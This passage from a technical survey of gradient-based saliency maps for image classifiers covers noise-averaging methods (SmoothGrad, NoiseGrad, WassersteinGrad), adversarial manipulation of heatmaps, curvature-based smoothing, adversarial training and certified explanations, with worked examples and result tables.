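VarGrad did very well in the remove-and-retrain test of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Removing the pixels it ranked highest and retraining the model lowered accuracy far more than doing the same with a single map's ranking. A version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients did equally well. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than a single map, and it was worse when applied to saliency or integrated gradients.

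The two successful methods are closely related, because the average of the squares is the square of the average plus the variance:

$$\mathbb E[(\partial_i f)^2] = (\mathbb E[\partial_i f])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\partial_i f).$$

For many images the average gradient is so small that the variance dominates. Both methods also tended to remove whole objects, which leaves a retrained network little redundant evidence to learn from. That probably explains much of their success, and it makes them useful for finding the informative region. But their success does not mean that a pixel's score measures its contribution to the output, as the linear example shows.

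### The original network or a blurred one

For Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected SmoothGrad map for the same $\sigma$ has the lowest infidelity to the original network. This follows from the same least-squares argument that links SmoothGrad to C-LIME. SmoothGrad computes the exact gradient of a blurred score, so one can object that it explains a model nobody uses, but that objection depends on the size of the input changes being considered.

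For $\max(0, x)$ at $x = -0.1$, the plain slope of 0 exactly predicts the effect of tiny changes. For changes with a standard deviation of 0.2, its infidelity is 0.0084, higher than the 0.0046 for the averaged slope of 0.31. SmoothGrad can thus describe the original network, but only its average response to noise of a chosen strength, and that noise is unlike the changes photographs normally undergo.

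Mehrpanah and colleagues, in the study that compared activation functions, try to measure what the blurring hides. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and blurred models. As a stand-in, they use the change in a heatmap's expected frequency, a measure of how much fine detail it has across the image. Averaged over 1,000 images, and multiplied by 10,000, the values were:

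| Network | Saliency map | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional, rounded ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

In the first network, SmoothGrad removed about a quarter of the expected frequency, but its maps still had more fine detail than plain saliency maps of the network with rounded activations. If training a new network is an option, training a smoother one therefore gives cleaner maps with no gap. However, moving a heatmap's bright region from the object to the background would leave its expected frequency unchanged, so a gap near zero does not guarantee that the same pixels are highlighted in both maps.

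Other work builds the smoothing into the network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* adds a Gaussian filter to an intermediate layer during training, and 65 participants in a human study judged the resulting maps more sufficient and trustworthy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) leaves the trained weights unchanged and replaces the hard on-off gates with soft ones when computing the explanation, which avoids repeated noisy evaluations. For a single ReLU under Gaussian noise, a soft gate can match the averaged slope exactly, because that average is the probability that the neuron is on. In a deep network the neurons' noise is correlated, so softening each gate separately generally gives a different result from averaging over noisy inputs.

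### Noise on the weights

In NoiseGrad, Bykov and colleagues leave the image unchanged and multiply every network weight by a random number with mean 1. They compute the gradient and average it over several such networks. In the first layer, multiplying a weight by $1 + e$ has the same effect on a neuron's weighted sum as changing its input from $x_i$ to $x_i(1 + e)$. This is equivalent to adding input noise that is drawn separately for each neuron and is proportional to the pixel's value, so a pixel with value zero gets no noise.

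"NoiseGrad" sets the noise level so that accuracy loses 5% of its margin over chance. A ten-class network with 90% accuracy has a margin of 80 percentage points, so its accuracy should fall to 86%. The paper's combined method, FusionGrad, adds noise to both the image and the weights at half the usual strength. In the paper's experiments, 10 samples were enough.

To test the methods, they pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs from CIFAR-10, so that only the digit could identify the class:

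| Method | Relevance on the digit | Faithfulness | Largest change under perturbation | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

Stability improved most, with FusionGrad's maps changing a fifth as much as plain saliency maps. Relevance on the digit rose by about the same amount for all three averaging methods. The gains in faithfulness were much smaller than the spread of about 0.15 in each method's scores. NoiseGrad also makes it harder to say what the map explains, because it averages over networks that did not make the prediction.

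### When the marked region moves

Averaging works well if noise makes each pixel of the heatmap brighter or darker at random. Essafouri and colleagues found that in weather forecasting, noise also moves the bright regions. They attributed a neural network's forecast of rain around Paris to the wind field several steps earlier. Noise that changed the forecast by only about 1% shifted the highlighted areas to neighbouring places, so a pixel-by-pixel average blurred them.

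They trace the movement to parts that image classifiers share. Noise can change which value is largest in a max-pooling layer, and the gradient moves with it. In an attention layer, noise can change which positions attend to each other. When a forecasting network takes its own output as its next input, the shifts can build up from step to step.

Their alternative, WassersteinGrad, treats each map as a pile of sand and looks for the pile that takes the least work to turn into all the others. If one noisy map puts all its relevance on pixel 3 and another on pixel 5, the ordinary average puts half on each, while WassersteinGrad puts it all on pixel 4, apart from some blurring that makes the computation practical. They report better faithfulness, robustness and sparseness than other gradient-based methods on regional weather data.

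The middle position is a sensible estimate for a storm that has drifted slightly, but neither noisy map marked pixel 4. If pixels 3 and 5 belonged to two separate objects, the method would highlight the gap between them. The method also discards the gradient's sign and rescales every map to the same total, so its result is no longer the gradient of a blurred score.

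## Stability under small and adversarial changes

SmoothGrad and most stability tests use random noise. But someone who wants to mislead the reader of a heatmap can choose the noise, and the worst small perturbation often changes the heatmap far more than a typical one.

### Largest and average change

The max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues measures the largest change in the heatmap $\Phi$ within a given distance of the input. A test with random noise instead estimates the average change over random perturbations $\delta$:

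$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\rVert.$$

The average and maximum changes in a heatmap can rank methods in opposite orders, even when both are measured over perturbations from the same ball. Suppose one method's heatmap changes by 0.2 under every perturbation, while another's changes by 1 under one perturbation in a hundred and not at all under the rest. The second method has a smaller average change (0.01 versus 0.2) but a larger maximum change (1 versus 0.2).

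Because images have so many inputs, a heatmap can easily be stable under random noise but not under small adversarial changes. Take an image with 150,528 inputs at a distance of 0.05 from the edge of its linear region, where the gradient changes abruptly. A random perturbation of length 1 typically moves the image only about 0.0026 towards that edge, about a nineteenth of the way. Random noise of this size will practically never cross the edge, but a perturbation of length 0.05 can reach it if it points straight at it. For the same reason, when studies report the largest change over a set of random copies, that figure can be far below the true maximum.

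Other researchers use the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the change in the heatmap and the change in the input. For the gradient of a ReLU network, this ratio can be infinite. For example, the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ when the input crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$, however short the step. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it stays finite, at 1.41 for any ball that reaches the line.

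### The same label with a different heatmap

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for perturbations that change the heatmap as much as possible while keeping the predicted label the same and changing no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. The largest change found this way is only a lower bound on the worst case. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, say that computing the exact maximum is likely intractable for most modern classifiers.

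Ghorbani and colleagues tested saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, using 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They scaled each heatmap to a fixed total, so that only relative importance counted. They then compared heatmaps by rank correlation, which uses the order of all the pixels, and by top-1000 overlap, the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that two heatmaps have in common. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 2%.

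As a baseline, each pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, about 3% of the usual range of 0 to 255. On average, less than 30% of the 1000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1000 for all three methods. Deliberate perturbations of the same size changed the heatmaps far more by both measures. Integrated gradients was the most robust method, but its heatmaps still changed greatly. For a photograph of a trailer truck, one perturbation moved the focus of all three heatmaps to a cloud above the truck, although the network still recognised the truck.

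The overlap of less than 30% overstates the harm done by random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact and disturbed only small patches. If a heatmap consists of thin bright lines, shifting them by one pixel removes almost all the overlap, but a viewer would hardly notice. A third measure, the distance the heatmap's centre of mass moves, agreed best with what people saw. Deliberate perturbations moved the centre much further than random ones.

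A smaller test on 100 images showed that the perturbations also worked against deep Taylor decomposition. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with random noise, the $z^+$-rule was much more stable than integrated gradients. However, Ghorbani and colleagues call integrated gradients the most robust method against deliberate perturbations. The ranking may therefore reverse, but this is weak evidence because the networks and measures differ.

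Their explanation starts from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. They illustrate this with a score $S = g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a curved function, for which the relative change in every gradient entry is

$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top\delta.$$

If each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation makes $w^\top\delta$ equal to $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. For a weight vector of fixed length, this sum can grow as the square root of the number of pixels. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found ImageNet photographs more fragile than the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

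But the example does not reproduce the effect they measured. The relative change is the same for every pixel, so the whole heatmap becomes brighter or darker. Once scaled to a fixed total, it is identical to the original, with a rank correlation of 1. Changing the ranking of the pixels requires at least two neurons with different weights, as in $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

### Steering a heatmap towards a chosen picture

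Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made hardly visible changes to photographs that caused their heatmaps to match a chosen target, pixel by pixel. In one example, the heatmap turned into the words "this explanation was manipulated". In another, a picture of a dog received the heatmap of a picture of a cat.

They did this for six methods: the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution, and LRP with the rules of deep Taylor decomposition. For each method, they tested a trained VGG-16 on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. The manipulated heatmaps closely resembled their targets by all three similarity measures. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. They got similar results with three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

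The $z^+$-rule's stability under random noise therefore doesn't protect against an adversarially chosen perturbation. Its insensitivity to the upper layers doesn't help either, because a perturbation also changes the lower-layer activations, which largely determine the heatmap.

### Curvature

All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the gradient's direction changes sharply over a short step along the surface, the surface is strongly curved there. Curvature measures how much the perpendicular direction turns per unit of distance, so a circle of radius 0.1 has a curvature of 10.

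In a ReLU network, these surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with softplus,

$$\operatorname{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. They prove that for two nearby inputs $x$ and $y$ on the same surface,

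$$\lVert n(x) - n(y)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(x, y) \le \beta C\, d(x, y).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d$ is the distance between the two inputs along the surface. If the surface folds back on itself, $d$ can be much longer than the straight line between them. The proof also assumes that the gradient does not become too small.

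The function $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ shows the effect of $\beta$. Its surface for an output of 1 has a right-angled corner at $(1, 1)$. With softplus in place of the ReLU, the corner becomes round:

| $\beta$ | Curvature at the corner | Gradient at $(1, 0.99)$ | Gradient at $(0.99, 1)$ | Gradient at $(3, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 707 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |
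| 10 | 7.1 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 1 | 0.7 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.88, 0.12) |

Their remedy is to keep the ReLU network for predictions and use softplus only when computing the heatmap. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original heatmap from manipulated images for both the gradient and LRP, although the theorem covers only the gradient. Heatmaps remained harder to manipulate even when the perturbation directly targeted the smoothed version. For a single neuron, the method equals averaging the gradient over bell-shaped noise. In deep networks, it performed about as well as SmoothGrad in robustness and in a pixel-removal test. It takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50.

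Dombrowski and colleagues find that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well. At that setting, the heatmap for $(3, 1)$ assigns 0.12 to an input that has no effect on the true output. Smoothing also changes the values the network computes, so a neuron with a total of 0 now outputs 0.69 instead of 0. More smoothing makes the heatmap more stable but increases both errors.

### Is the network or the method unstable?

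Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the saliency map, which correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed input. Dombrowski and colleagues object that these perturbations preserve only the label and often change the output considerably, so the heatmap may be showing the effect of the perturbation. Ghorbani and colleagues report no significant change in the network's confidence. Both accounts can be true, because a large change in the scores can have little effect on the softmax probabilities. If one class leads another by 15 and the lead falls to 10, its probability falls only from 0.9999997 to 0.99995.

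Dombrowski and colleagues kept the output constant, but a faithful heatmap may have to change even when the output does not. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has the same output at $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$, but a faithful heatmap has to shift from $x_1$ to $x_2$ between them.

If the heatmap changes but the function it explains does not, the method is at fault. Dombrowski and colleagues mention an earlier test of this, which adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel it. For example, the neuron $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1.5 at $(1, 0.5)$. Adding 1 to both inputs and giving the neuron a bias of −1 leaves the output and gradient unchanged, but gradient × input changes from $(2, -0.5)$ to $(4, -1.5)$. The $w^+$-rule has a similar flaw, because its relevances jump when an input rises just above zero, even though the neuron is linear there.

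Infidelity can be used to check whether the difference between the two heatmaps comes from the network. It does if the method's heatmaps accurately predict the effect of small changes at both inputs, but the answer can depend on the size of those changes. At these two inputs, the gradient is exact for changes much smaller than 0.01. For random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1, SmoothGrad is more accurate than the gradient, and its two heatmaps hardly differ.

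Dombrowski and colleagues advise against limiting how much a heatmap can change under every small perturbation, because if a perturbation substantially changes the output, the heatmap should show why. They limit the change only between inputs with the same output, but $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows that a large change can be correct even then.

### Training for stable heatmaps

If the instability comes from the network, the obvious remedy is to train a different one. Adversarial training replaces training images with perturbed copies that the current network is especially likely to misclassify, so that it learns to classify them correctly. This is meant to make predictions robust to such perturbations, but it also produces cleaner saliency maps.

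One reason is visible in a linear classifier. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measure robustness by the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. For a classifier that looks only at the sign of $w^\top x$, this distance is

$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A linear classifier with no bias term is more robust to small changes in an input when the input is farther from the decision boundary. For the input $(3, 4)$, this distance is 3 with the weights $(1, 0)$ and 5 with the weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, which point in the same direction as the input. No weights give a larger distance, so the most robust linear classifier for an image has a gradient that looks like the image. "On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability" reports that more robust ResNet50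 networks also had saliency maps more like the image, though the link was weaker than in linear models. The paper warns against equating this resemblance with interpretability.

There is a second reason these heatmaps are sparse, with most of the total on a few pixels. If every pixel can change by $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation lowers a linear score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Training against this perturbation penalises the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which favours gradients with many entries near zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces the sparsity to an implicit penalty of this type.

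Cleaner heatmaps are not necessarily harder to manipulate. Levine and colleagues trained a small network adversarially on handwritten digits, then perturbed images to change the heatmap. The top quarter of pixels before and after the perturbation overlapped by 58.5%, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network. When they trained the network to keep its heatmap constant under such perturbations, the overlap rose above 80%, with a slight loss of accuracy.

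*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with feature smoothing, which adds a blurred copy of an early layer's output to that output. It compares three networks on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). Each cell of the table gives the values for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. Relative output stability measures the change in the saliency map relative to the change in the network's outputs, and lower values are better.

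| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity (Gini index) | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9, 79.9, 80.3 | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9, 80.5, 80.8 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3, 70.8, 66.6 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |

Under Gaussian noise, adversarial training made the saliency maps more stable on all three datasets, and smoothing helped further. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability, perhaps partly because a robust network's outputs change less, which makes any change in the heatmap look larger by comparison. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* says that smoothing restores relative output stability, but on CIFAR-10 the gain is only 0.01, and ordinary training still has the best value on every dataset.

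Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and 30 on ImageNette. Faithfulness, measured by removing pixels, was at least as good with smoothing as with ordinary training: 0.23 versus 0.22 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.24 versus 0.20 on CIFAR-10, and 0.19 versus 0.13 on ImageNette. In the human study, 58% of participants found the smoothed network's maps the most comprehensible, 27% chose adversarial training alone, and 15% chose ordinary training. Participants judged how well a map seemed to explain the decision, but could not check whether it did.

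*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies ways to reduce curvature with less computation than an explicit penalty requires. In vision transformers with softmax attention, it finds that stability depends instead on the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly attention spreads over the patches.

### Certified heatmaps

Even with these remedies, a stronger search might still find a damaging perturbation. A certificate guarantees that there are none up to a stated size. Certificates usually rely on randomised smoothing, which uses noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does.

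Levine and colleagues first tried to certify SmoothGrad itself, using absolute gradients scaled so that the largest entry is 1. With the usual 50 copies, the sampling uncertainty was 0.395 for each pixel, so two pixels' averages had to differ by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be sure which was larger. With 8,192 copies, the uncertainty fell to 0.031, but the guarantees were still too weak to be useful.

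Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, replaces each noisy copy's heatmap with ones for the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10%, and zeros for the rest. The average for a pixel is then the share of copies in which it ranks near the top. A perturbation of length $\rho$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by that length, which can change the share only so much. If $\Phi$ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ for the noise level, a pixel with share $p$ stays ahead of every pixel whose share is at most

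$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $\rho = \sigma/4$, this is 0.78.

At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels are guaranteed to stay in the top $K$ if the pixel in place $i$ stays ahead of the one in place $2K - i$. If fewer than $i$ stayed, at least $K - i + 1$ pixels would have to enter the top $K$ from below. At least one of them would come from below place $2K - i$ and would have to overtake one of the first $i$ pixels.

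This certificate gives one number for a whole image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They divide the pixels of each noisy heatmap into the top $K$ percent and the rest. If a pixel falls on the same side in more than a share $\tau$ of the noisy copies, it receives a certificate, and otherwise the method abstains. For every perturbation shorter than

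$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

a certified pixel stays on the same side in most copies. With their settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is 0.10. They use 100 copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%.

The certificate thus uses stability under random noise to guarantee stability under worst-case changes, but only for the smoothed heatmap, not for the original heatmap of the clean image.

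Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. Their composite LRP used the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, the $z^+$-rule in the convolutional layers and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule in the first layer. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the most certified pixels, and LRP came second. The gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had almost none.

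They also arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and explained one class at a time. When only the top 10% of pixels counted as important, almost all the pixels certified as important for RISE and LRP lay in the quarter showing that class. Removing these pixels also lowered the network's confidence faster than removing those certified for the other pixel-level methods. But RISE needs 6,000 masks for each heatmap, so certifying one image takes about 600,000 forward passes. LRP needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes, but Anani and colleagues did not test it on the vision transformer.

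The guarantee covers only very small perturbations. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed each of the 150,528 pixel values to change by 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing them all by that amount gives a perturbation of length 12, over 100 times the certified radius. With $\tau = 0.75$, certifying a perturbation that long would require noise with a standard deviation 18 times the full pixel range. A stricter $\tau$ enlarges the radius a little, but at $\tau = 0.95$ no method had any certified pixels, because even 100 agreeing copies out of 100 establish a share of only about 93% at that confidence level, below the required 95%.

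Most of the covered perturbations are also unlike anything a camera would produce. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of randomised smoothing in general. Its alternative shapes the noise to follow the directions in which similar data vary, and gives stronger guarantees along those directions.

### Heatmaps that are stable because they leave something out

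Anani and colleagues also computed heatmaps at the last convolutional layer and enlarged them to image size. In the convolutional networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation now had the highest share of certified pixels. Their heatmaps were almost the same grid pattern for every image, which Anani and colleagues attribute to max-pooling. In the two-by-two test, these heatmaps picked out the correct quarter no more often than chance. Removing the marked pixels still lowered the network's confidence sharply, probably because a grid of holes disrupts any image.

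The $z^+$-rule can also be stable because its heatmap barely depends on which class is predicted. In the earlier example with the matrix $M$, the heatmaps for classes A and B are practically equal after ten layers. Suppose a perturbation barely affects these ten layers but changes the prediction from A to B in the layers above. The explanation should now be different, but the heatmap stays practically the same. This would improve the method's score on a stability test, and a certificate for the heatmap would still be valid.

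The composite that Anani and colleagues certified keeps more information about the class, enough to find the correct quarter of a grid. Their test cannot show whether the fine detail within that quarter depends on the class. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that even a very stable heatmap can highlight a misleading region, and it trains networks to produce heatmaps that are both stable and well placed. For a network already in use, the random-class test of Sixt and colleagues is a simple check. If the heatmaps for two competing classes are nearly identical, the heatmap would barely change even if the prediction switched from one class to the other.
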